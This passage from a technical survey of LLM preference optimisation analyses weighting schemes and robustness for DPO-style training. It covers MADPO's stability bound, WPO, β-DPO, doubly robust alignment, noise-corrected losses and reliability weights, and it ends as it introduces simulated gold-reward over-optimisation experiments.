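When the reward model agrees with the label, the weight stays between 0.99 and about 1.42. Rho writes that the weight of very easy pairs settles at a small positive value, but it returns to 1 for any c_min above zero and falls only to 0.5 when c_min is zero. The weight changes much more when the label contradicts the reward model. At a margin of −3, a human label has less than 1/2000 of its usual weight, so MADPO effectively discards it.

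The cap at −τ handles stronger disagreement. Without it, the weight would grow roughly as exp((1 − c_min) · |ŝ|) as the margin became more negative, and one mislabelled pair with a margin of −20 would count as much as 22,000 ordinary ones. With the cap, such a pair gets the ordinary DPO loss. In a stress test with deliberately reversed labels, Rho confirmed that gradients spike without the cap.

### Conditions for plug-in stability

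Now let s be the margin that the ideal reward model would give to the same pair. For a fixed policy, the ideal and estimated losses share the factor log σ(βh), so they differ by |log σ(βh)| · |w(s) − w(ŝ)|. Rho bounds this difference in three steps:

1. The factor |log σ(βh)| is at most some constant L_θ for every policy under consideration.
2. The weight function is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is limited: |w(s) − w(ŝ)| ≤ L_w · |s − ŝ|.
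3. The margin is Lipschitz in the reward model's parameters: |s − ŝ| ≤ L_φ · ‖φ̂ − φ\*‖, where φ̂ are the fitted parameters and φ\* the ideal ones.

The loss on any pair therefore changes by at most L_θ · L_w · L_φ · ‖φ̂ − φ\*‖. A statistical bound on the parameter error completes the proof.

The first two steps would work for any loss that multiplies a policy term by a weight. Such a loss is stable if the policy term is bounded, the weight has no jumps and a bounded slope, and the estimated margins are accurate. The third step is one way to show that the margins are accurate. Using a reward model as a labeller violates the condition on jumps, because a tiny reward error can reverse a label and change the DPO loss by β · |h|. The squared loss that Fisch and colleagues use to match a target margin satisfies the conditions if the margins are bounded.

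MADPO meets the Lipschitz condition only with its cap, because the uncapped weight has no finite Lipschitz constant over all margins. With the cap and the settings in the table, L_w is about 3. The weight is steepest just above −τ, where it goes from 0.19 to 1 over half a unit of margin.

Rho calls the bound on the policy term mild, arguing that it only rules out probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. However, the proof needs a single bound that holds for all policies and pairs. If training lowered the log-probability of a chosen response by 300 nats relative to the rejected one, the term would be 30 at a beta of 0.1. A response of several hundred tokens could reach that with an average drop of less than one nat per token.

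However, the bound holds for every allowed policy at once, so it applies to the policy that training produces, even though that policy depends on the data. Some proofs in this area lack this property. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) criticises earlier analyses of robust versions of DPO for proving loss bounds at a fixed parameter value and then applying them at values selected by the data.

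### How large the bound is

Rho takes the bound on the parameter error from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, who derived it for policies trained on preference labels with random flips. Applied to the reward model, it states that with probability at least 1 − ρ,

‖φ̂ − φ\*‖ ≤ (C / γ) · √((d + log(1/ρ)) / n) + C′ · B · √(κ + α₂/γ + α₁α₂B).

Here n is the number of pairs, d is the number of parameters, and B bounds the length of the parameter vector. The constants α₁ and α₂ bound the score's gradient and curvature with respect to the parameters, and C and C′ are unspecified. The norm on the left gives more weight to directions in parameter space that the comparisons test well, and adds a small weight κ to every direction.

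The factor γ comes from the flattest part of the logistic function. If scores lie between −α₀ and α₀, then

1/γ = 2 + exp(−4α₀) + exp(4α₀).

This is about 57 when α₀ is 1 and about 490 million when α₀ is 5. Chowdhury and colleagues bound a difference of log-ratios between a trained policy and a reference policy, which involves four scores. A reward margin involves only two, so 2α₀ could replace 4α₀ in the exponents, which would reduce the values to about 9.5 and 22,000.

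In Rho's experiment, the reward model was trained on 97,712 pairs using low-rank adapters on a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters. Based on that model's dimensions, the adapters have about 81 million parameters, so √(d/n) is about 29. With the unspecified constants set to 1 and scores limited to 1, the first term of the bound exceeds 1,600. Yet with the table's settings every weight lies between 0 and 1.42, so the loss on a pair can't change by more than 1.42 · L_θ even if the reward model is useless. Since L_w is about 3, the theorem improves on this trivial limit only when its bound on the error in the margins is below about 0.5.

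More data would shrink the first term but not the second, which does not contain n. The second term can vanish only when α₂ is zero, which means the score is linear in the trainable parameters, as with a frozen network and a trainable last layer. Chowdhury and colleagues state that the error will not vanish for neural policies. The nonlinear bound of Zhu and colleagues had a similar term that more data would not remove. κ appears in the norm used in the proof but not in the loss that Rho minimises to fit the reward model, although Rho interprets the second term as the stabilising effect of gentle regularisation through κ.

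Even a linear reward needs good coverage for the per-pair guarantee. Without curvature, the second term is C′ · B · √κ. Making κ very small does not help if the data leave some direction almost untested, because L_φ can then be as large as 2α₁/√κ. The product of the two stays at about 2α₁B, which is as large as any margin could be. Zhu and colleagues' counterexample, in which a single comparison tests the harmful feature, is an example. For a linear reward, the squared margin error averaged over the training pairs vanishes if κ shrinks in proportion to d/n. An average guarantee is therefore much easier to obtain than the uniform one that Rho emphasises.

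The theorem also does not count a bias that the judges share as an error, because the ideal parameters φ\* reproduce it.

### From the loss to the policy

Suppose that the ideal loss L and the estimated loss L̂ differ by at most g at every value of the policy parameters θ. Let θ\* minimise L and θ̂ minimise L̂. By the argument that gave the 2e bound for the penalised objective, L(θ̂) is at most L(θ\*) + 2g, so the policy trained with estimated weights comes within 2g of the lowest ideal loss. To show that it is also close to the ideal policy, one needs an assumption about the shape of L. If L is strongly convex with constant m, it curves upwards in every direction at a rate of at least m, and L(θ̂) − L(θ\*) is at least (m/2) · ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖². Combining the two inequalities gives

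‖θ̂ − θ\*‖ ≤ 2√(g/m).

Rho's theorem stops before this step, which requires curvature that DPO losses often lack because they become very flat where preferences are clear. Consider a single pair with a weight of 1 and unlimited labels. If people are evenly split, moving βh by 0.09 from its best value raises the expected loss by 0.001. If the true margin is 8, moving βh from 8 to 12 raises the loss by the same amount. With a β of 0.1, that change of 4 in βh is 40 nats of implicit margin.

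Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state this requirement as an assumption in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. For their own variant of DPO, they use the gap in training loss to bound the mean squared error of the policy's log-probability differences. The bound requires the logistic curvature, σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)), to have a positive minimum over the dataset at the best policy in the class. This curvature is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.0003 for a margin of 8. It is zero when the best implicit margin is infinite, as in Fisch and colleagues' example.

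Strong convexity in the parameters themselves is even harder to establish. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves it for log-linear policies, which train a single layer on top of fixed features, assuming that the compared responses differ in every feature direction. Even then, if the feature vectors have length at most 1, m for ordinary DPO cannot exceed β² divided by the number of features, which is 0.0000024 for 4,096 features and β = 0.1. A loss gap of 0.01 would then allow the parameters to move by 128. MADPO's weights, at most 1.42 in the table, barely change this.

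For a full network, strong convexity can fail. Chowdhury and colleagues' lower bound on the curvature of the loss is a positive term proportional to β² minus 2βα₂, so a smaller β makes the bound more likely to be negative. The loss also has zero curvature along the parameter changes, noted earlier, that leave every output unchanged.

The square root in the bound also slows convergence. If g shrinks as 1/√n, the parameter error shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* obtains this rate for its own methods, which train against the worst data distribution near the observed one. Ordinary DPO needs only four times as much data to halve the error. The proof for ordinary DPO uses the gradient of the loss, but that approach fails when the worst distribution changes with the policy.

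MADPO does not have this problem, because its weights stay fixed while the policy trains. If the gradients of L and L̂ differ by at most g′, strong convexity gives ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖ ≤ g′/m, a bound with no square root. The gradient gap is proportional to the error in the weights, and hence to the reward error. A version of Rho's theorem for gradients would therefore give a faster rate wherever strong convexity holds.

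Going from parameters to true reward requires another assumption about coverage. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that a log-linear DPO policy loses at most

r_max · √(K/2) · (parameter error)

in true reward, where r_max is the highest possible reward. The number K compares how much the features vary under the policies in the class with how much they vary under the reference policy. They expect that K can be of the same order as the number of features. If K were 4,096, the factor √(K/2) would be 45, so the parameters would have to be very accurate for the bound to be useful.

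That result measures distance from the policy DPO would learn from unlimited data, which is the optimal policy for the penalised objective. MADPO is designed to learn a different policy.

### Where the weighted loss has its minimum

A short calculation, which extends one in Rho's appendix to the case of an imperfect reward model, shows where MADPO's loss leads. Take two responses, y and y′. Let s now be the true margin of y over y′, and ŝ the reward model's estimate of it. Annotators choose y with probability σ(s), and this label gets the weight w(ŝ). They choose y′ with probability σ(−s), and that label gets the weight w(−ŝ). If h is the implicit margin of y over y′, the expected loss is

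−σ(s) · w(ŝ) · log σ(βh) − σ(−s) · w(−ŝ) · log σ(−βh).

Setting its derivative to zero gives

βh = s + log(w(ŝ) / w(−ŝ)).

If a weighting rule gives both labels the same weight, the logarithm is zero and the policy learns the true margin, however wrong the reward model is. Reward errors then matter only when the policy cannot fit every pair, because the weights affect which pairs it fits best.

MADPO's two weights are unequal. When ŝ is smaller in size than τ, their ratio simplifies and the minimum is at

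βh = s + (c − 1) · ŝ.

With a perfect reward model, this equals c · s, which is the result in Rho's Proposition 4.1. For close pairs, c is near 4, so the policy separates the responses as if beta were a quarter of its stated value.

Now suppose the true margin is 0.5, so 62% of annotators choose the better response. If the reward model is right, βh is 1.98. If it has the sign wrong and estimates −0.5, βh is −0.98, and the policy learns to prefer the worse response despite unlimited human labels that favour the better one. This is consistent with the stability theorem, which allows a margin error of 1 to change the loss by up to 3 · L_θ, more than enough to move the minimum to the other side of zero.

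On close pairs, each unit of reward error moves βh by almost three units under MADPO, compared with one unit when a policy maximises the penalised reward or matches a target margin exactly. The human labels offer some protection, because the learned preference reverses only when the estimated margin falls below −s/(c − 1), or −0.17 in this example. A policy that maximises the score reverses its preference as soon as the estimated margin is negative. But once an error is large enough to reverse the preference under MADPO, it can push the policy further in the wrong direction than maximising the score would, so weighting a loss is not always a milder use of a reward model.

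Very large errors do less harm than moderate ones because of the cap. If the true margin is 4 and the estimate is −4, βh is −4.8. If the estimate is −10, both labels have weights close to 1, so βh is 4.0, almost exactly the true margin.

The cap also removes most of the damping that MADPO is supposed to apply to obvious preferences. When ŝ is at least τ, the opposing label has a weight of 1, and the minimum is at

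βh = s + log(σ(cŝ) / σ(ŝ)).

Because σ(cŝ) is at least one half, the reduction cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69. For a correctly estimated margin of 10, Proposition 4.1 would give a βh of 5.3 with the table's settings, but the actual minimum is at 9.995. With a c_min of zero, the proposition would give 0.7, and the actual minimum is at 9.6. Rho states the proposition for all pairs, but the proof uses the low-margin formula for both weights. A second proposition, for obvious pairs, correctly shows that a smaller c lowers the learned margin, but it does not show by how much.

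Proposition 4.1 can also fail below the threshold when a prompt has more than two responses. Suppose A beats B by 3 and B beats C by 3, so A beats C by 6, and the learned rewards match these margins. The target for βh is 11.0 for A over B, 11.0 for B over C and 9.5 for A over C, so the clearest preference has the smallest target. A policy's implicit margins must add up, so a policy that met the first two targets would have a βh of 22 between A and C. No policy can therefore meet all three targets.

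The calculation assumes that the reward model's estimate is independent of the label it weights. In Rho's procedure it isn't, because the reward model and the policy learn from the same 97,712 pairs. A reward model that had memorised every label would always score the chosen response higher. Every label would then receive the weight for agreement, whichever response the annotator chose, so the weights would be symmetric and the intended amplification of close preferences would disappear. A model trained for one pass, as Rho's was, presumably falls between independence and full memorisation. The stability theorem still holds when the data are reused, because it bounds the loss for any fitted parameters close to φ\*. The two propositions do not cover this case, because they average over labels with the margins held fixed. Fitting the reward model on separate pairs would restore the independence.

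### Weights taken from the policy itself

Some methods avoid errors from a separate reward model by computing weights from the policy under training. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, weight data written by other models to make it resemble the policy's own output. If we drew pairs of responses from the current policy and kept only those that the dataset labels, each pair would appear at a rate proportional to the product of its two responses' probabilities under the policy. Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) therefore multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by that product.

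Probabilities of whole responses are very small, so Zhou and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. They also divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point, which brings the weights of the policy's own outputs closer to 1. They treat the weights as constants when computing gradients, because otherwise the policy could reduce the loss by making the responses in the dataset less likely.

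The product is the same whichever response the annotator chose, so by the formula above, WPO, unlike MADPO, leaves the minimum for each pair at the true margin. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) also describes WPO as changing how much each pair contributes while keeping DPO's objective. With a limited policy class, those contributions still affect the result, as Gopalan and colleagues showed for the mix of pairs in ordinary DPO with their three-response example.

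On a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, WPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 33.8% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 28.2% for DPO. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also finds that WPO consistently improves on DPO, but points out that WPO's weights do not correctly adjust for data from other models. An exact adjustment would divide by each response's probability under the model that wrote it.

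Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, change beta instead of adding a weight. In their tests with a small dialogue model, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the win rate from 42% to 33% when the two responses in each pair were similar in quality, but improved it when the gap was large. Their method sets beta for each batch of pairs by the rule

β_batch = (1 + a · (average of M − M₀)) · β₀,

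where M is β₀ times the policy's current implicit margin on a pair, M₀ is a running average of M, and a is between 0 and 1. Batches that the policy already separates well get a higher beta and hence a smaller target for h, since the minimum is at h = s/β.

On a mixture with 40% large-gap pairs, setting beta separately for each pair gave a win rate of only 16.8%, compared with 29.2% for ordinary DPO and 34.9% for the batch rule. Rho notes that the batch rule can also fail. If a batch's average falls more than 1/a below M₀, beta becomes negative and training favours the rejected responses.

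Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that beta also multiplies the gradient, whose size with respect to the implicit margin is β/2 at the start of training. Doubling beta for a batch therefore halves its eventual target margin but doubles its initial gradient, so batches given a higher beta out of caution have more influence early in training. In Kruzhilov's experiments with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, the policy's KL divergence was 0.83 per token at a beta of 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01, but at 0.0005 the policy barely moved. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW partly hide the effect.

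Wu and colleagues' method also filters each batch, keeping 80% of the pairs and favouring those whose M is close to M₀. If M₀ is positive, this filter is asymmetric in the same way as MADPO's weights. Under the Gaussian score they use, a label that agrees with the policy by M scores exp(2 · M · M₀ / v) times as high as the opposite label on the same pair, where v is the variance of M. This ratio is 2.7 when M = v = 1 and M₀ = 0.5. Keeping most of the batch weakens the effect, but the filter still favours preferences that the policy already has, including mistaken ones. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also derives weights from the policy's own margins, which it standardises because raw margins grow during training.

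## Losses designed to tolerate errors from the first stage

Under MADPO, an error in the reward margin of a close pair changes the policy's margin by almost three times as much. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) explains that weighted losses are generally sensitive to errors in the estimated weights. These errors affect the result at first order, so halving them only halves their effect. Adding a correction term to the loss can often remove the first-order effect, and researchers have applied this idea to preference training. They have also tried optimising against a range of plausible reward models and modifying the loss to account for wrong labels.

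### Doubly robust alignment

Medical statisticians often estimate a treatment's effect with two models, one that predicts who receives the treatment and one that predicts how patients fare. A doubly robust estimator combines them so that the estimate is accurate in large samples if either model is correct. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to preference data.

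Their target is the probability that people prefer a response from the policy π to one from π₀, the policy that wrote the responses in the dataset. Let g(y, y′) be the true probability that people prefer y to y′, and let ĝ be a fitted preference model, such as the logistic function of a reward margin. The direct estimate averages ĝ over responses from π and responses in the data, so it inherits every error in ĝ. Xu and colleagues add a correction from each labelled pair:

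½ · [π(y₁)/π̂₀(y₁) − π(y₂)/π̂₀(y₂)] · (Z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)).

Z is 1 if the annotator preferred y₁ and 0 otherwise, so the last factor is the preference model's error on the label. The ratios reweight these errors from the responses in the data to the responses that π produces. They use an estimate π̂₀ because the data often come from another model or a mixture of models.

If ĝ(y, y′) and ĝ(y′, y) add up to one, a short calculation gives the bias of the corrected estimate. It is the average, with y from π and y′ from π₀, of

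(1 − π₀(y)/π̂₀(y)) · (ĝ(y, y′) − g(y, y′)).

The first factor is zero when the estimate of π₀ is right, and the second is zero when the preference model is right.

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, which π₀ produces equally often. People prefer A to B 70% of the time, but the preference model estimates 40%. Consider a policy that always answers A and is compared with π₀. Half the time π₀ also answers A, which counts as an even chance, so the policy's true probability of winning is 0.60. The table shows what each method would estimate with unlimited data.

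| Estimated π₀ probability of A (true value 0.5) | Preference model alone | Ratios alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 3.00 | 1.20 |

In the second row both models are wrong, and the combined error of 0.04 is a quarter of the error from either model alone. In the last row the correction increases the error, and the estimated probability exceeds 1. In this example, the correction increases the error once π̂₀ is too low by more than a factor of two. For a 500-token response, an average error of 0.0014 nats per token is enough to reach that factor. Developers can avoid this problem if they sampled the responses themselves from a known model. When Xu and colleagues made both models wrong in a simulation, the error barely fell beyond 800 comparisons.

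For training, they maximise the corrected estimate minus β times the KL divergence from π̂₀. They prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best one in its class by at most the order of

β + √(v/n) + v/n + (error in π̂₀) · (error in ĝ),

where v measures the complexity of the policy class, n is the number of comparisons, and the errors are root mean squares over the data. The result doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model. If that model does hold and rewards are bounded, the same form of bound applies to the loss in true reward. In their corresponding bounds for other methods, the reward error appears alone for PPO and the error in π̂₀ appears alone for DPO. If both errors are 0.1, the product is only 0.01.

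This guarantee depends on coverage. Xu and colleagues assume that π/π₀ stays below some constant for every policy in the class, and their appendix shows that the product term is multiplied by that constant. In the earlier example of a rare, overrated response, the ratio reached 6,900 at a beta of 1. Most sets of 1,000 comparisons would have no label to correct that response's score. If a set had one, that label could move the estimated probability by about 3.45. Xu and colleagues clip large ratios to keep training stable, but clipping also weakens the correction for rare responses, where a reward model is most likely to be wrong.

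The theory also requires ĝ and π̂₀ to be independent of the comparisons used for the correction. Developers can arrange this by splitting the data and fitting the two models on one part.

Other work considers different first-stage errors. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) applies a similar correction to labels from AI judges, using density ratios and the residuals between human and AI judgements. This addresses a bias that more labels from the same AI judge could not remove. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, learns a policy without assuming that a logistic function, or any other known function, links rewards to choices. The method still assumes that a single number per response pair determines the preference.

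### Orthogonal losses

The product of errors also appears in a method for fitting reward models. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the time that people take to choose, since a quick choice suggests a strong preference. They borrow a model from psychology in which a person accumulates noisy evidence, at a rate equal to the reward difference r, until it reaches one of two thresholds. Let Y be +1 or −1 according to the choice, and T the time taken. With thresholds at ±1, the model implies

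r = (average of Y) / (average of T).

One could first estimate the expected time t̂ for each pair and then fit r by minimising (Y − r · t̂)². The minimum is at r = (average of Y) / t̂, so if t̂ is 10% too high, the fitted reward difference is 9% too low. Sawarni and colleagues instead minimise

(Y − (T − t̂) · r̃ − r · t̂)²,

where r̃ is a rough first estimate of the reward difference, perhaps from ordinary logistic regression. Writing r₀ and t₀ for the true values, the minimum is now at

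r = r₀ + (t₀ − t̂) · (r₀ − r̃) / t̂.

If t̂ is 10% too high and r̃ is 20% too low, the result is only 1.8% too low.

This loss is Neyman-orthogonal, which means that, at the true values, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the quantity being learned has zero derivative with respect to the first-stage estimates in every direction. Small first-stage errors therefore barely change the gradient or the location of the minimum. For linear rewards, Sawarni and colleagues prove that if first-stage errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), the final estimate is asymptotically as accurate as if the expected times were known.

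The guarantee covers errors in estimating response times, but it still requires the psychological model to be correct. One difficulty is that the time before deliberation, which includes reading, may vary with the text in language tasks, as Sawarni and colleagues note. Their main analysis treats this time as known, and they show that a small error in it has only a second-order effect. Their experiments generated the choices and response times from the same psychological model, so they do not test whether annotators behave as it assumes.

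### Distilling one reward model or several

Fisch and colleagues make no attempt to cancel reward errors when they train a policy to match a single reward model. Their distillation loss is

(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂) − β · h)²,

where h is the implicit margin of y₁ over y₂. An exact fit to every pair gives the same policy as maximising the penalised reward, including the effect of every reward error. The proof of this equivalence requires a reference policy that can produce every response, a set of pairs that covers all of them, finite rewards and a fully flexible policy class. It makes no assumption about how people choose or about the accuracy of r̂.

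Finite targets prevent infinite margins, but they don't prevent probability from moving to text that nobody has evaluated. Real datasets contain few of the possible pairs, and the loss depends only on the difference within each pair. A policy could therefore cut the probability of both responses in a pair from 10% to 0.1%, and raise the probability of unevaluated text, without changing the loss.

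To allow for errors in r̂, Fisch and colleagues use a family of reward models r₁, …, r_k and look for the policy that maximises the smallest value, over the family, of

(average of rᵢ over π) − (average of rᵢ over π₀) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Subtracting the reference policy's average score removes the arbitrary offset in each model's scores. The reference policy then has a value of zero under every model, so the best policy has a value of at least zero under every model. If the family includes the true reward, the trained policy is therefore no worse than the reference policy. If the closest model's margins are all within e of the true margins, the trained policy is at most e worse than the reference policy.

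Fisch and colleagues convert this into a problem that needs no sampling from the policy. For a single reward model, the highest attainable value is β · KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π is that model's optimal policy. They conclude that the solution for a family of reward models is whichever of their optimal policies is closest to π₀ by this measure. That is correct if the family contains every weighted average of its members, but it can fail for a short list of models. For example, if one model scores A higher than B by 1, another scores B higher than A by 1, and π₀ produces both equally often, the policy with the best worst case is π₀, which is not optimal for either model.

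The loss they use in practice is

(smallest distillation loss over the family) + γ · KL(π₀ ‖ π).

Because the loss takes the minimum over the reward models, the policy needs to match only one of them. In the example with β = γ = 1, the best implicit margins are about 0.9 and −0.9, so the policy follows one model even though the models completely disagree. The protection comes mainly from the added KL term, which shrinks margins and penalizes the policy for dropping responses that the reference policy produces. Fisch and colleagues show that even with a single reward model, this term amounts to pessimism over all rewards whose margins are close to that model's in mean square.

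The choice of the family of reward models matters more when the true worst case can be computed. A family with no good model gives no useful guarantee, and one that is too broad barely moves the policy from the reference. Fisch and colleagues recommend the smallest family that contains a reasonable approximation to the truth. In their tests, they trained five reward models on subsets of preference pairs, varying how often the longer answer won so that the models would differ in their sensitivity to length. This approach requires developers to suspect the bias in advance. If all the models overrate the same response, optimising against the lowest score among them will not reveal the error.

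### Adversarial rewards

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the list of reward models with a search over a whole class. For each policy, they look for a reward function that gives the policy a low score while still fitting the comparisons well. They then choose the policy with the highest resulting value:

maximise over π the minimum over r of η · [(average of r over π) − (average of r over a baseline) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)] + L(r).

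L(r) is the usual average logistic loss of r on the comparisons, and η sets how much a low policy score counts relative to a good fit. Lowering a response's reward makes the fit much worse if the comparisons have tested that response thoroughly. If they have hardly tested it, its reward can fall with little effect on the fit, so the policy gains nothing by relying on it.

Searching over reward functions for every candidate policy would be impractical with a language model, but the problem simplifies in four steps.

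1. Swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the search over reward functions comes first.
2. For a fixed r, the best policy is the familiar π_r, proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), and the penalised reward it attains is β · log Z, where Z is the normalising sum.
3. This leaves a single minimisation over r of η · [β · log Z − (average of r over the baseline)] + L(r).
4. Substitute r = β · log(π_r/π₀) + β · log Z. The terms in log Z cancel, and L(r) becomes the DPO loss.

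After dropping a constant, the objective is

DPO loss + η · β · (average of −log π(y) over baseline responses).

The added term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline responses, for which Liu and colleagues use the chosen responses in the dataset. They illustrate the effect with three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which a beats b. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the probability of b is zero, however the policy divides the remainder between a and c. The supervised term is lowest when all of that remainder goes to a. Changing beta could not do this, because in DPO beta changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction.

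If the baseline is instead the reference policy, the added term equals KL(π₀ ‖ π) up to a constant. The objective then matches a pessimistic version of DPO that Fisch and colleagues derive, with γ = η · β. The third step is also useful on its own for fitting a separate reward model with a penalty on high scores that the data do not support. Estimating log Z would require samples from the reference policy.

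Liu and colleagues prove that the loss in true reward, relative to any policy that the data cover well, shrinks as 1/√N for N comparisons. They assume that the class of reward functions includes the true one and that all rewards lie between 0 and R. As with other pessimistic methods, the bound does not depend on how well the data cover other policies. However, it grows roughly as exp(2R), like the bound for χPO. When R is 5, the bound falls below 5, the largest possible loss, only with more than seven million comparisons, even with the most favourable values of the other terms.

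The guarantee applies to the simpler objective only if the swap in the first step is valid. The swap is valid when the class of reward functions is compact and convex, as with bounded linear rewards on fixed features. The average of two neural networks' scores is generally not the output of another network of the same size, so the proof does not automatically cover a trainable network. The supervised term may still help with such a network, but it raises the probability of the chosen response even when the annotator chose the wrong one.

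### Correcting for a known rate of wrong labels

Besides genuinely disagreeing, annotators sometimes misread answers or click the wrong button. Suppose that such accidents reverse each label with probability ε, below one half. Conservative DPO (cDPO) smooths the labels by using the loss

(1 − ε) · ℓ(h) + ε · ℓ(−h), where ℓ(h) = −log σ(β · h).

*Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) derives this as an upper bound on the exact negative log-likelihood of a noisy label, and points out that it is biased. Chowdhury and colleagues propose an unbiased alternative, called robust DPO or rDPO:

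[(1 − ε) · ℓ(h) − ε · ℓ(−h)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the accidental reversals, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on the original labels. If 80% of people truly prefer a response and 20% of labels are reversed (ε = 0.2), the response wins 68% of the recorded labels. With unlimited labels, the learned margin is 0.75 for plain DPO, 0.44 for cDPO and 1.39, the true value, for rDPO. The smoothing in cDPO makes the policy more cautious, but in this case it moves the margin further from the true value than plain DPO does.

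The correction needs a good estimate of ε. If a developer assumes ε = 0.3 in this example, rDPO learns a margin of 2.94. If the assumed rate exceeds 0.32, the share of labels that favor the losing response, the loss has no minimum and the margin grows without limit. The same happens at any positive ε when a pair has only one label and the policy can fit each pair separately, because the subtracted term keeps rewarding a larger margin. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that when a label is reversed, rDPO makes larger updates in the wrong direction than DPO does. They argue that the updates are right on average because fewer than half of the labels are reversed.

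A single error rate for all comparisons also doesn't indicate which labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability that each comparison's label is flipped. A comparison with a probability of 0.5 has no effect on training, and above 0.5 the gradient can reverse. According to *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, that method is consistent only if its model of the flip probability is correct.

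### Reliability weights

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO) estimates a weight w between 0 and 1 for each comparison, without a model of why labels go wrong. Let p be the probability that the policy's implicit margin assigns to the recorded label. RW-DPO takes the probability of observing that label to be

w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p).

A comparison with weight w = 1 has its usual DPO loss. With w = ½, it has no influence, and with w = 0, training treats the label as reversed. Because each comparison has its own weight, training could discount any label by lowering its weight, so the method penalises weights below 1. The penalty is a function of −log w that rises with slope λ at first, then flattens, and stays constant once w falls below a saturation weight. The penalty for completely reversing a label is therefore finite.

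Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the weights. Let m = tanh(d/2), where d is the standardised implicit margin in favour of the recorded label. If m is zero or positive, w is 1. Otherwise the new weight is

w = min{1, k · (1 − m) / (2|m| · (1 + k))}, with k = max(0, λ + log(w_old) / a),

where a controls how quickly the penalty flattens. As w falls, k falls too, which allows the next update to lower w further. The table shows this for λ = 1.72 and a saturation weight of 0.3, with the margin held fixed.

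| Standardised margin for the recorded label | Weight after one update | Weight after many updates |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| −3 | 0.67 | 0 |

A contradiction does not prove that a label is wrong, because some people genuinely prefer the response that most people reject. Suppose the true margin d is known exactly, there is one annotation, and a flipped label is as likely as a sound one. The smallest possible probability of misclassifying the label is

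1 / (1 + exp(|d|)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a sound label contradicts the reward margin is 50% at a margin of 0, 27% at 1, 4.7% at 3 and 0.7% at 5. Even at a margin of 5, about 670 in 100,000 sound labels would contradict it and could be mistaken for flips. To identify every flip, margins must grow in proportion to log n, where n is the number of comparisons, and log(100,000) is 11.5. If 10% of labels are flipped, a label that contradicts the margin is more likely to be flipped than sound only when the margin exceeds log 9, or about 2.2.

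The method's consistency theorem applies to a linear model in which every label is either sound or fully reversed. It allows a fixed fraction of labels to be reversed, but it requires margins that grow faster than log n, an initial DPO fit that points in the right direction, and a label-discounting threshold that shrinks to zero. A later proposition covers some fixed thresholds, including the settings in the table, if each weight update runs to convergence. Neither result covers the settings used in the language-model experiments, which discount suspicious labels but keep every weight above one half and so never reverse a label.

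The initial fit is the weakest point, because RW-DPO uses the policy's own margins to choose which labels to down-weight. If annotators make mistakes at random, DPO can still learn which response is better. If they tend to choose the longer answer by mistake, DPO may learn that tendency, and RW-DPO may then down-weight the correct labels. Genuine disagreement is also a risk. Suppose 70% of people prefer one of two responses, for a true margin of 0.85, and RW-DPO gives the minority's labels a weight of 0.71. The loss then has no finite minimum, and the policy's margin keeps growing. This happens for any minority weight below 0.77.

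Developers could use the same likelihood and update when fitting a separate reward model, replacing the implicit margin with the reward margin. Fewer wrong labels would then affect the scores used in the second stage. The detection limit would still apply, since it holds even when the margins are exact. The consistency theorem would hold only for a linear reward model refitted after each weight update, and only under the same conditions.

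Weighting the policy's data with a frozen reward model would stop the policy from confirming its own mistakes, but it would be riskier. If the reward model strongly overrated long answers, training would discount, and perhaps reverse, correct labels that favour short ones. Doubly robust training instead treats disagreements between the labels and the reward model as evidence that the reward model is wrong. It is the better choice when most of the contradicted labels are correct, while reliability weights are better when most are mistakes. Neither method can correct the score of a response unlike any in the comparisons.

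## Experiments with a simulated true reward

The proofs do not show how quickly training finds the errors in an ordinary reward model. Measuring this requires the true reward of everything the policy produces, and asking people for it would be slow and expensive. Most experiments therefore simulate the human with a large, fixed reward model, whose "gold" reward is defined as the true reward. This model labels pairs of responses, and a smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from those labels. Researchers then optimise a policy against the proxy, score its responses with both models, and plot the two average scores against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point.

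### The first over-optimisation curves

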